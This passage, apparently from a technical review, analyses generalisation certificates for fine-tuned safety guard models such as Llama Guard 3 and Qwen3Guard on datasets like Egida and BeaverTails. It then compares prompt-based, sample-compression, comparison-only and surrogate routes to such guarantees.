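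Lamb and colleagues trained their small adapters directly, but the theory also allows an operator to distil a guard model in the same way. When labels are scarce, the student would have to be much smaller than those adapters. By the Hoeffding formula, a 3,426-bit code adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound on BeaverTails and more than 100 on Egida. Distillation might also help less with a guard model, because a verdict has only about one token for the teacher to correct. However, it needs no labels, so an operator could train the student on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and use the few labelled examples for the teacher and the certificate.

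## How tight are the certificates obtained for guard models?

Lamb and colleagues obtained certificates between 0.169 and 0.395 for five guard models on four datasets, using their most compressed adapters. These certificates are far below the error rate of a constant guess on the two large datasets but not on the smallest, where an operator could probably get a better guarantee by leaving the guard model untuned.

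### The experiment

The guard models are Llama Guard 3, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion. The text they judge differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Text to judge | Source of responses | Training and certification | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Response to a jailbreak attempt | Ten open-weight chat models | 792 | 196 |
| OpenAI Moderation | User's prompt alone | None | 1,344 | 336 |
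| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt and response together | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 1,925 |
| BeaverTails | Response | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 33,396 |

For each model and dataset, Lamb and colleagues trained LoRA at ranks 1, 2 and 4, LoRA-XS at ranks 2 and 4, and LoRA-GT with one, two or four trained numbers per layer. They rounded every adapter to 2 and to 4 bits per number. For LoRA-XS and LoRA-GT, they report the version with the lowest certificate and count the bits needed to record that choice. For LoRA, where they list every certificate as 1.000, they report the version with the lowest test error. They used the same random seed for every run, so we don't know how much the results would vary with other seeds.

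The table gives the results for 0–1 loss after rounding. (They also certified the models' predicted probabilities, with a different loss.)

| Dataset and model | LoRA error | LoRA-XS error | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT error | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Egida** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.991 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.961 | 0.204 | 0.395 |
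| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.995 | 0.173 | 0.361 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.994 | 0.143 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.996 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
| **OpenAI Moderation** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.933 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.110 | 0.250 | 0.885 | 0.202 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.964 | 0.149 | 0.298 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.939 | 0.134 | 0.259 |
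| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.965 | 0.143 | 0.265 |
| **Aegis 2.0** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.118 | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.118 | 0.185 | 0.382 | 0.282 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.397 | 0.139 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.106 | 0.178 | 0.395 | 0.176 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.112 | 0.149 | 0.393 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| **BeaverTails** | | | | | |
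| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.146 | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.168 | 0.174 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.243 | 0.213 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.230 | 0.165 | 0.174 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.141 | 0.168 | 0.225 | 0.162 | 0.169 |

LoRA-GT has the lowest certificate in all 20 rows, and no certificate is below the test error.

### How much of a certificate is penalty

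The table above doesn't show how much of each certificate is training error and how much is the penalty for the search. We can recover both by computing the code length and solving the bound for the training error. The next table gives both for LoRA-GT on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, assuming 10 bits for the seed and 5 for the choice of configuration.

| Dataset | Code length (bits) | Training error | Penalty | Certificate | Test error |
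|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 115 | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.360 | 0.158 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 115 | 0.119 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 335 | 0.131 | 0.047 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| BeaverTails | 115 | 0.160 | 0.009 | 0.169 | 0.162 |

The penalty makes up more than half of the certificate on Egida but almost none of it on BeaverTails, so the BeaverTails certificate can only get much lower if the model makes fewer errors.

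The gap between certificate and test error can be a misleading measure of tightness. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on Aegis, the gap is only 0.9 percentage points (0.186 against 0.177), but the certificate includes a penalty of about 4.4 points on top of the training error. The training error must therefore have been about 14.2 per cent, which is 3.5 points below the test error. An adapter with 56 trained numbers can hardly overfit 28,984 examples that badly, and a difference of about four standard errors is unlikely to be chance, so the training and test splits of Aegis probably contain slightly different kinds of data.

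Many BeaverTails rows aren't independent, because several crowdworkers labelled each question–answer pair. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports 333,963 rows but only 99,734 different pairs and 16,851 different prompts. Counting each pair once raises the certificate from 0.169 to about 0.177, and counting each prompt once raises it to about 0.20. The BeaverTails result therefore holds even under a very pessimistic count of the data, mainly because the code is so short.

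### Why small samples favour 2 bits

On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, the best LoRA-GT adapter for each of the five models uses 2 bits per number and nearly always one number per layer. On Aegis, all five best adapters use 4 bits per number and two or four numbers per layer. On BeaverTails, four of the five use 4 bits per number.

Llama Guard 3 1B is a good example because Lamb and colleagues give more of its results. An adapter with one number per layer at 2 bits has a code of about 75 bits, while one with four numbers per layer at 4 bits has a code of about 303 bits. On Egida, the adapter with the shorter code has a certificate of 0.394 and the one with the longer code has 0.568. To match 0.394, the adapter with the longer code would need a training error of about 7 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for the other. Extra precision is unlikely to reduce the error that much.

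On BeaverTails, the same two code lengths give penalties of about 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. The long adapter has the lower certificate because it reduces the training error by more than the 0.8-point difference. The exception is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, for which 2-bit rounding did no measurable harm. Its test error was 0.163 before rounding and 0.162 after, so the short adapter has the lower certificate because of its smaller penalty.

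An earlier account of this work, the ICML 2026 abstract *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, presents functional distortion (the change in risk caused by rounding) as a practical way to select adapters because it tracks both test error and the certificate. The November paper drops this recommendation and selects adapters by their certificates, treating distortion as one side of a trade-off with code length.

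The November results suggest that this was the right decision. Searching for a better rounding scale lowered the average distortion but did not consistently lower test error. At 2 bits, test error fell for 42 of the 60 adapters and rose for 18. At 4 bits, where distortion was already small, test error fell for 26 and rose for 26. Distortion is useful for identifying badly rounded adapters, but it is not much help in choosing between decent ones.

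### The cost in accuracy

Certifiable adapters make more mistakes. The table averages the test errors over the five models.

| Dataset | LoRA | LoRA-GT | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 9.9% | 16.9% | 71% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 10.2% | 15.7% | 54% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 11.3% | 18.5% | 64% |
| BeaverTails | 14.3% | 17.8% | 25% |

LoRA-GT makes 50 to 70 per cent more errors than plain LoRA on three of the four datasets. On Egida, plain LoRA misclassifies 9 to 11 per cent of test cases and LoRA-GT misclassifies 14 to 20 per cent. Both abstracts describe the loss of performance as minimal, which is hard to accept for a safety classifier.

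The comparison somewhat favours LoRA, since Lamb and colleagues picked the LoRA version with the lowest test error but the LoRA-GT version with the lowest certificate. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the LoRA-GT adapter with the lowest certificate has a test error of 0.204, but another LoRA-GT adapter reached 0.153. The small test sets also make individual rows unreliable. For Llama Guard 3 8B on Egida, LoRA made 22 errors and LoRA-GT made 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages are stronger evidence of a real difference, and on BeaverTails, which has 33,396 test examples, every model is clearly worse with LoRA-GT.

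The 25 per cent increase in error on BeaverTails also understates how much worse LoRA-GT is than LoRA. BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on whether a response was safe only 81.68 per cent of the time. If we read this as the agreement between two labels for the same pair, the labels conflict in 18.3 per cent of cases. A classifier that gives one verdict per pair must disagree with one of the two conflicting labels, so its error rate cannot be below about 9.2 per cent. On this reading, at most 5.1 points of LoRA's 14.3 per cent error are avoidable, and LoRA-GT adds another 3.5 points.

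Choosing an adapter by its certificate can mean choosing a much worse classifier. On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 1B has a certificate of 0.322 with LoRA-GT and 0.382 with LoRA-XS, so an operator who wants the stronger guarantee would pick LoRA-GT. But the test error is 28.2 per cent with LoRA-GT, compared with 18.5 per cent with LoRA-XS.

### Does the adapter matter more than the size of the model?

Lamb and colleagues conclude that the tightness of a certificate depends more on the complexity of the adapter than on the size of the backbone. They compared five adapter types, including two TinyLoRA variants, for each combination of model, dataset and loss. In 39 of the 40 combinations, ranking the adapters by code length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate.

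We can check the claim by comparing the average fall in the 0–1 certificate from LoRA-XS to LoRA-GT with the gap between the best and worst models' 0–1 certificates under LoRA-GT.

| Dataset | Fall from LoRA-XS to LoRA-GT | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 61 points | 3.5 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66 points | 4.7 points |
| Aegis 2.0 | 15 points | 14 points |
| BeaverTails | 4.2 points | 5.7 points |

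On the small datasets, the adapter is overwhelmingly more important. On Aegis the choice of backbone matters about as much, and on BeaverTails slightly more. (Replacing LoRA would still make a huge difference on all four, since its certificates are close to 1.)

However, the differences between models' certificates have little to do with model size. The 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard have nearly the same certificates, 0.186 against 0.178 on Aegis and 0.174 against 0.169 on BeaverTails. The outlier is Llama Guard 3 1B, which is larger than the smallest Qwen3Guard and has the highest LoRA-GT certificate on every dataset.

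A likely reason is that Llama Guard 3 1B was weak before fine-tuning. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that, untuned, it had an F1 score of 0.374 on OpenAI Moderation, compared with 0.788 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A rule that flagged every prompt would score 0.474. Plain LoRA can bring the small model's error rate on Aegis to 11.8 per cent, about the same as the others, but LoRA-GT, which trains at most 64 numbers for the whole model, can't. An adapter that small needs a backbone that already classifies well, and parameter count is a poor guide to whether it does.

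Backbone size has a small direct effect on the penalty because LoRA-GT trains the same number of values in every layer, so models with more layers need longer codes. With one 2-bit number per layer, the code is about 75 bits long for Llama Guard 3 1B, which has 16 layers, and about 115 bits for the two larger Qwen3Guard models, which have 36. The penalty on Egida is about 18 points for Llama Guard 3 1B and about 21 for the other two. Llama Guard 3 1B's higher training error more than cancels this advantage.

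The match between code length and certificates is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula for the certificate includes code length, so on a small sample a longer code gives a higher certificate almost regardless of what the classifier does. Showing that simple adapters generalise better would require comparing the gap between training and test error across adapters. The test errors alone don't support the idea that simpler is better, since LoRA has by far the longest codes and the lowest test error in all 20 rows.

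Lamb and colleagues repeated the experiment on a guard model from a third family, Nemotron 4B. The compact adapters again had the lowest certificates on all four datasets, and those for LoRA and LoRA-XS were much higher. The method isn't limited to Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, but the same objection applies to the ranking of the adapters.

### Comparison with a constant guess

Lamb and colleagues compare their certificates with random guessing, which has an error rate of 0.5. Whether a certificate is informative depends instead on the share of unsafe examples in each dataset.

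| Dataset | Unsafe share | Error of best constant guess | LoRA-GT certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 33–36% | 0.33–0.36 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31.1% | 0.311 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 52–59% | 0.41–0.48 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 55.4% | 0.446 | 0.169–0.226 |

The Egida labels come from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). Five of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and three of them judged each response, although Lamb and colleagues describe a majority vote of five. Of the 3,000 labels, 1,044 were "unsafe". The published counts of agreements and disagreements imply that a majority labelled between 325 and 363 of the responses "unsafe", so a rule that always answers "safe" is wrong about 33 to 36 per cent of the time.

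The Egida certificates are all non-vacuous, but none is clearly below the error of a constant guess. Test errors of 14 to 20 per cent show that the classifiers are much better than that, but the certificates can't establish it. The shortfall is fairly small. With the same code and training error, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard would need about 1,040 examples instead of 792 for a certificate of 0.33. With the existing 792, it would need a training error of about 12.8 per cent instead of 15.1.

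For OpenAI Moderation, *SafeRoute* (2025) reports 522 harmful prompts among 1,680, a proportion of 0.311. All five LoRA-GT certificates are below this, but two of them, 0.298 and 0.305, are only just below it. The proportion is an estimate and could be off by about two percentage points in either direction. The other three certificates, between 0.258 and 0.265, are informative even allowing for this error.

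The share of unsafe examples in Aegis depends on whether one counts the 5,200 refusals that a language model wrote in reply to harmful prompts. Among the 29,048 examples with human labels, Ghosh and colleagues report 15,012 (52 per cent) with a majority for "unsafe". They treat another 3,840, labelled "needs caution", as safe. Lamb and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is, so including the refusals would raise the share to 59 per cent. Every LoRA-GT and LoRA-XS certificate on Aegis is informative at either share, and every one on BeaverTails is informative too. With tens of thousands of labels, an operator can therefore use the larger LoRA-XS adapter and still have an informative certificate, though on BeaverTails LoRA-XS is only slightly more accurate on average than LoRA-GT.

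### Comparison with the untuned guard model

The downloaded guard model is already a classifier before the operator fine-tunes it. Nobody used the operator's sample to choose it, so the bound for a classifier fixed in advance can be computed on the whole sample. Lamb and colleagues don't report the model's error rate or a certificate for it.

The certificate for Llama Guard 3 8B can be roughly estimated from the results of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who found that the model agreed with their human raters 77.67 per cent of the time on the Egida responses, excluding "uncertain" labels. An error rate of 22.3 per cent on 792 examples gives a certificate of about 0.26, which is informative and far below the 0.382 for the same model with LoRA-GT. The estimate uses individual raters' labels instead of the majority vote, but the two certificates are far enough apart that the estimate could be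 off by a good deal and still be the lower one.

Ghosh and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.788 for this model on OpenAI Moderation. Because the dataset has only 522 harmful prompts, that score implies an error rate of at most 16.7 per cent. With 1,344 examples, this gives a certificate of 0.193 or lower, whereas the certificate after fine-tuning is 0.259.

On both small datasets, fine-tuning with LoRA-GT therefore seems to make the guarantee worse. It probably makes the classifier better, at least on Egida, where the test error of 14.3 per cent is well below 22.3 per cent, but the penalty for 107 bits of code is larger than the improvement in accuracy. For Aegis, the published F1 score on prompts is consistent with any error rate up to 31 per cent for the untuned model, so we can't tell whether its certificate would be above or below LoRA-GT's 0.235.

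These benchmarks probably favour untuned guard models, because their hazard categories overlap heavily with the ones the models' makers trained for. An operator whose policy forbids, say, personalised financial advice could start from a much higher error rate. Even a short adapter might then reduce the error rate by more than the penalty adds.

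## Which other routes give certificates for language-model classifiers?

Besides compressing an adapter, an operator can limit how much a classifier depends on the sample by tuning a short prompt, training on a small part of the sample, or using the sample only to compare candidate models. All three lead to certificates through the weighted union bound. An operator can also transfer a certificate from a simpler model to the deployed one, or certify a classifier with random noise in its weights. A short prompt seems most promising for an operator with a few hundred labels. For large samples, transferring a certificate could give an informative guarantee for plain LoRA.

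### Short prompts

A prompt is a string of text, so the set of possible prompts is countable and a language model can serve as a prior over them. The prior weight of a prompt is the probability that the language model would write it. For a prompt with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, a point mass has the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

Ordinary English takes fewer bits to encode under this prior than gibberish does. The sum also has to include a term for the probability of stopping after the last token, just as an adapter file has to include its own length.

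*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Each class of image has its own prompt, and the prior is the language model LLaMA-7B. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, hand-written prompts had a training error of 24.3 per cent, a test error of 25.6 per cent and a certificate of 31.9 per cent. The penalty of 7.6 points corresponds to a KL divergence of about 15,000 nats, or 15 per class, and is this small because there are 1.28 million training images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes, the certificate with only 20 images per class was 63.4 per cent for prompts with a test error of 13.8 per cent.

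Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the method on a safety task with very few labels. They wanted a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in ETHOS, a public set of online comments. A search algorithm edited the prompt for 200 steps to minimise the certificate. To make sensible prompts more probable, they gave the prior a short introduction saying that a prompt for hate speech detection would follow.

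The best result was "Is this hate speech?", which has a KL divergence of 17.4 nats, or 25 bits. It misclassified 13.1 per cent of 160 examples, and Madras and colleagues report a certificate of 0.468 at 90 per cent confidence. They state that they used a bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin:

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+\sqrt{2\hat R_S(Q)\,c}+2c,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\beta}}{n}.$$

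Here $c=0.143$, so the bound is $0.131+0.194+0.287=0.612$. The reported 0.468 comes from using $c$ instead of $2c$ as the last term. It still happens to be a valid certificate, because the formula with a single $c$ is the square-root bound that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved. Inverting the binary kl with the same $c$ lowers the certificate to 0.370.

The difference matters because about 43 per cent of ETHOS comments count as hate speech, so a rule that never flags anything is wrong 43 per cent of the time. The reported certificate does not guarantee a lower error rate than that, but the one from kl inversion does. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts, using $n=160$ for every row. The search tested some of them on fewer examples, so only the first row is an actual result.

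| Question | Text given to the prior | KL (nats) | Sample error | Reported | Stated formula | kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | Short introduction | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.468 | 0.612 | 0.370 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.734 | 1.047 | 0.508 |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Optimised text | 28.9 | 0.133 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.436 |
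| A 30-word question tuned for accuracy | Short introduction | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.953 | 1.508 | 0.585 |

The 30-word question had the lowest error on the sample but a test error of 14.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for "Is this hate speech?". Overfitting would produce this pattern, though Madras and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

The prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk, so an operator may write the introduction from general knowledge of the task or tune it on separate examples. Madras and colleagues tuned theirs, the optimised text in the third row, to make four prompts from an earlier search on the same task more probable. They don't say whether that search used separate examples. If it used the same examples as the empirical risk, the figures in the third row aren't certificates.

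Two smaller corrections apply to the first row. The search tested promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size depended on the results. A union bound over all sizes up to 160 would cover this and add $\ln 160$, or 5.1 nats. Choosing the best of three priors afterwards adds another 1.1 nats. Together they raise the certificate from 0.370 to about 0.41, still just below 0.43.

A prompt this short could be useful for guard models. On a dataset the size of Egida, with an empirical risk of 0.15 and 95 per cent confidence, a divergence of 17.4 nats gives a certificate of 0.251, compared with 0.336 for the 92-bit adapter. A full safety policy would take many more bits. The 30-word question takes 2.8 nats per word, and at that rate a 300-word policy would take about 1,200 bits, more than one bit for each Egida example. But the operator could write the policy before looking at the sample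 and include it in the text given to the prior, so that only later edits would add bits.

The main weakness is that a prompt can only bring out abilities the model already has. Nobody knows whether rewording alone could get a guard model's error on Egida down to 15 per cent. The certificate can also be invalid if the model's training data included examples from the sample. Akinwande and colleagues point out that their bounds assume CLIP never saw the images in the sample, which they can't verify because CLIP's training data are not public. The same problem arises with Gemini and a public dataset like ETHOS.

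### Training on a few chosen examples

If a classifier learned from only a few of the labelled examples, the others can be used to test it. The certificate then only has to account for how the operator chose those few. Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, makes any training method work this way. It starts with an initial model and an empty training set. It runs the model on the whole sample, moves the example with the highest loss into the training set, and trains on that set. It repeats these steps until the model classifies all the remaining examples correctly.

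Suppose the final training set has $k$ of the $n$ examples. For any particular choice of $k$ examples, the other $n-k$ are independent of the classifier, so an ordinary Chernoff bound applies to them. There are $\binom nk$ possible choices, and the prior divides the chance of failure equally among them. In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet and colleagues derive this bound:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R\,\|\,R\big)\le\frac{1}{n-k}\left[\ln\binom nk+\ln\frac{1}{\zeta(k)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n-k}}{\beta}\right],\qquad \zeta(k)=\frac{6}{\pi^2(k+1)^2}.$$

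The empirical risk $\hat R$ is computed only on the $n-k$ examples left out of training, and $\zeta(k)$ is the share of the prior assigned to training sets of size $k$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of trained parameters, so it applies equally to a plain LoRA adapter and one with 32 trained parameters. It also holds at every step of the algorithm simultaneously, so an operator can stop early and keep the model with the lowest certificate.

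One test of Pick-To-Learn fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The model was first trained in the usual way on half of the training data. Pick-To-Learn then selected reviews from the other half, which had about 144,000, adding 32 at a time to the set used for further training. The final set had about 1,138 reviews, or 0.8 per cent of that half. The average certificate over five runs was 13.9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The test error was 5.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for ordinary training.

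Specifying which 1,138 reviews the algorithm chose takes about 6,640 nats, or 8.4 bits per review, which accounts for nearly all of the penalty. Ordinary training on the first half adds nothing to the penalty because those reviews aren't in the certification sample, but it uses up half of the labels.

A much better bound is available if the final model makes no errors on the remaining examples. It relies on a property called preference: if the algorithm selects a set $T$ from a dataset, it would also select $T$ from any smaller dataset that contains $T$. A new example that the model misclassifies would change the selection, so the error rate can't exceed the probability that a new example changes the selection. With confidence $1-\beta$, this probability is at most the $\varepsilon$ that solves

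$$\frac{\binom nk(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}}{\sum_{m=k}^{n-1}\binom mk(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}}=\frac\beta n.$$

In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved that this bound on the probability of a change cannot be improved without further assumptions. In their example, an algorithm selects from a set of random numbers between 0 and 1 in increasing order, until one exceeds a threshold that depends on its position in that order. With suitable thresholds, the bound fails with a probability as close to $\beta$ as one likes. The proof doesn't rule out better bounds for a particular training method or for the error rate itself.

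The bound for preferent algorithms can be much tighter than the kl bound. Bazinet and colleagues trained networks to distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9, with no errors left on the remaining examples. The kl bound gave a certificate of 10.5 per cent and the bound for preferent algorithms gave 2.5 per cent, while the test error was 0.8 per cent. The DistilBERT model didn't reach zero errors, so only the kl bound applied to it.

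Guard models will rarely reach zero errors either, because human labels conflict. About 9 per cent of BeaverTails labels can't be matched by any classifier, so Pick-To-Learn would have to select at least that share to reach zero errors, and the certificate can't be lower than the share selected. Stopping early avoids this requirement, but the algorithm always selects the examples with the highest loss, and in a noisy dataset many of these are probably mislabelled. Even if it worked as well as on Amazon reviews, selecting 0.8 per cent of BeaverTails and leaving an error of 15 per cent, the certificate would be about 0.28. LoRA-GT's certificates on BeaverTails are already lower, between 0.169 and 0.226.

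On Egida, selecting ten examples adds about as much to the certificate as the 92-bit adapter does. If plain LoRA trained on those ten misclassified 15 per cent of the other 782, the certificate would be 0.327. Ten examples are very few for fine-tuning, though the guard model already works reasonably well without any. The operator also has to make training exactly repeatable, by fixing the random seed and the order of the examples, because the proof requires the selected examples to determine the classifier.

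### Tuning by comparisons alone

Ordinary fine-tuning uses gradients, which carry a great deal of information about individual examples. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, instead let the training algorithm learn only which of two models did better on the sample. Their method, BBoxER, works as follows:

1. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a random change to some of the model's weights.
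2. The operator runs the changed model on the whole sample and compares its score with the best score so far.
3. The algorithm learns only whether the new model won, and uses this to choose the next proposal.

With a fixed random seed, the outcomes of the comparisons completely determine the final model. After $b$ comparisons with two possible outcomes each, there are at most $2^b$ possible final models, however many weights the algorithm changes. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, and a union bound over all $2^b$ models then limit the gap between empirical and true risk, with probability at least $1-\beta$, to

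$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

This is essentially the Occam bound for a file of $b$ bits. The bit budgets for adapters therefore also limit the number of comparisons, to 23 on Egida for a gap of 0.10 and to 2,168 on BeaverTails for a gap of 0.05. Some evolutionary algorithms use comparisons with more than two outcomes, and a comparison with three outcomes counts as 1.6 bits.

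Labiad and colleagues tested BBoxER on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 7,473 training examples. In one experiment they changed all the normalisation layers of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model. After 150 comparisons, its average test accuracy over five runs had risen from 80.0 to 82.9 per cent. The formula gives a gap of 8.5 percentage points for that many comparisons, at 95 per cent confidence.

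The gap is therefore much larger than the improvement. If accuracy on the training problems is about the same as on the test problems, the guaranteed accuracy after tuning is about 74 per cent. The untuned model doesn't need the union bound, and its guaranteed accuracy on the same problems is about 79 per cent. As with LoRA-GT on the small safety datasets, tuning improves the model but lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Shrinking the gap to the size of the improvement would take more than 60,000 problems.

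Running several searches side by side uses the bits more efficiently. If an operator runs three independent searches of 150 comparisons each and keeps the best result, the final model depends only on the 150 outcomes in the winning search and on which search won. The 450 comparisons therefore use only about 152 bits. In a single run with a related scheme, Labiad and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B by 7.1 points, from 56.9 per cent, with a budget of 300.

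The maths tasks aren't classification, but the bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it would also cover a guard model. The drawback is computing time, since each comparison requires a pass over the sample. Using the full budget of 2,168 comparisons on BeaverTails would take about 650 million verdicts. On a sample as small as Egida, the passes would take little time. The algorithm also uses less memory than fine-tuning because it needs no gradients.

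### Borrowing a certificate from a simpler model

These methods all restrict how an operator trains the deployed classifier. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the deployed classifier $f$ alone and certify a simpler one, $h$, called the surrogate. Whenever $f$ is wrong about a text, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big].$$

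The operator bounds $R(h)$ with any of the usual methods. Estimating the probability of disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so the operator can use unlabelled text from the same source and add a small margin from the binomial distribution. In tests on handwritten digits, one to two thousand unlabelled examples were enough, and more made little difference. Neither model can have been trained on these examples unless the certificate accounts for it. Either bound can fail, so the operator adds their failure probabilities together.

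The experiments used Amazon reviews and fully fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2. The surrogates were SubLoRA adapters of about 2 kilobytes, trained on roughly 500,000 labelled reviews and trained to match the fine-tuned models on about 2.75 million unlabelled ones. The table reports the Huber loss, which is a smoothed version of the difference between the predicted probability and the label and is at most 0.18.

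| Model | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's certificate | Deployed model's test loss | Deployed model's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.152 |

A model that gave every review a probability of one half would have a Huber loss of 0.08, so only the DistilBERT certificate is informative. For 0–1 loss, the surrogates' certificates were 14.4 per cent for DistilBERT and 25.1 per cent for GPT-2, and the certificates for both deployed models were below 50 per cent.

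The certificate is loose partly because the penalty for the surrogates' code length enters it twice. This happens because the surrogates learned from the same unlabelled reviews that were used to measure the disagreement. An operator with plenty of unlabelled traffic could avoid the double penalty by training the surrogates on one part of it and measuring disagreement on another.

This route might also certify plain LoRA. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has a test error of 14.1 per cent with LoRA and 16.2 per cent with LoRA-GT, and the LoRA-GT certificate is 0.169. The error rates differ by 2.1 points, so the two classifiers must disagree on at least 2.1 per cent of texts. Adding this to the LoRA-GT certificate gives a certificate for LoRA of at least 0.190. If LoRA-GT also misclassifies four fifths of the texts that LoRA misclassifies, the two disagree on 7.7 per cent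 of texts and the certificate for LoRA is about 0.25. This is well below the 0.446 of a constant guess, whereas the direct certificate for LoRA is close to 1.

On Egida, the method fails with LoRA-GT as the surrogate. The LoRA-GT certificate for the same model is 0.360. The two classifiers' test errors are 9.7 and 15.8 per cent, so they disagree on at least 6 per cent of examples, and the certificate for LoRA would be about 0.42 or higher. The untuned guard model isn't good enough either. Llama Guard 3 8B has an estimated certificate of 0.26, but its error rate is about 11 points higher than LoRA's, which brings the certificate for LoRA to at least 0.37.

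A certificate for $f$ obtained this way is never lower than the surrogate's own, even if $f$ is far more accurate. This is because the bound counts every disagreement as a possible error by $f$, including those where $f$ is right and the surrogate is wrong. Deploying LoRA instead of LoRA-GT would therefore weaken the operator's guarantee, even though the classifier would probably be better.

The surrogate can be an uncompressed model. In their image experiments, Bazinet and colleagues got the lowest certificates from surrogates trained on a random part of the labelled data, with a held-out bound on the rest. On CIFAR-10 this gave 17.4 per cent for a deployed network with a test error of 5.8 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent from a compressed surrogate. For a guard model, the surrogate could be a second plain LoRA adapter trained on, say, 250,000 BeaverTails examples and tested on the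 remaining 50,567, while the deployed adapter could still learn from all the labels. If the surrogate had an error rate of 14.5 per cent and disagreed with the deployed adapter on 5 per cent of texts, the certificate for the deployed adapter would be about 20 per cent.

Disagreement can also be used to check changes to a deployed model. Operators often round the backbone's weights to save memory, so the model they run is no longer the one they certified. Bazinet and colleagues bounded the disagreement between the Amazon review models and their 4-bit versions at about 2 per cent, so rounding could add at most about 2 percentage points to the error rate.

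### Random weights and data-dependent priors

With a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, all the changes training makes to them add to the KL divergence. A data-dependent prior avoids most of this increase. The operator splits the labelled sample into $S_1$ and $S_2$, trains a model on $S_1$, and centres the prior $P_{S_1}$ on its weights. Further training, which may use both parts, then produces the posterior. The operator computes the certificate on $S_2$ alone, using the binary-kl bound with $P_{S_1}$ as the prior and the size of $S_2$ as $n$. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on $S_2$.

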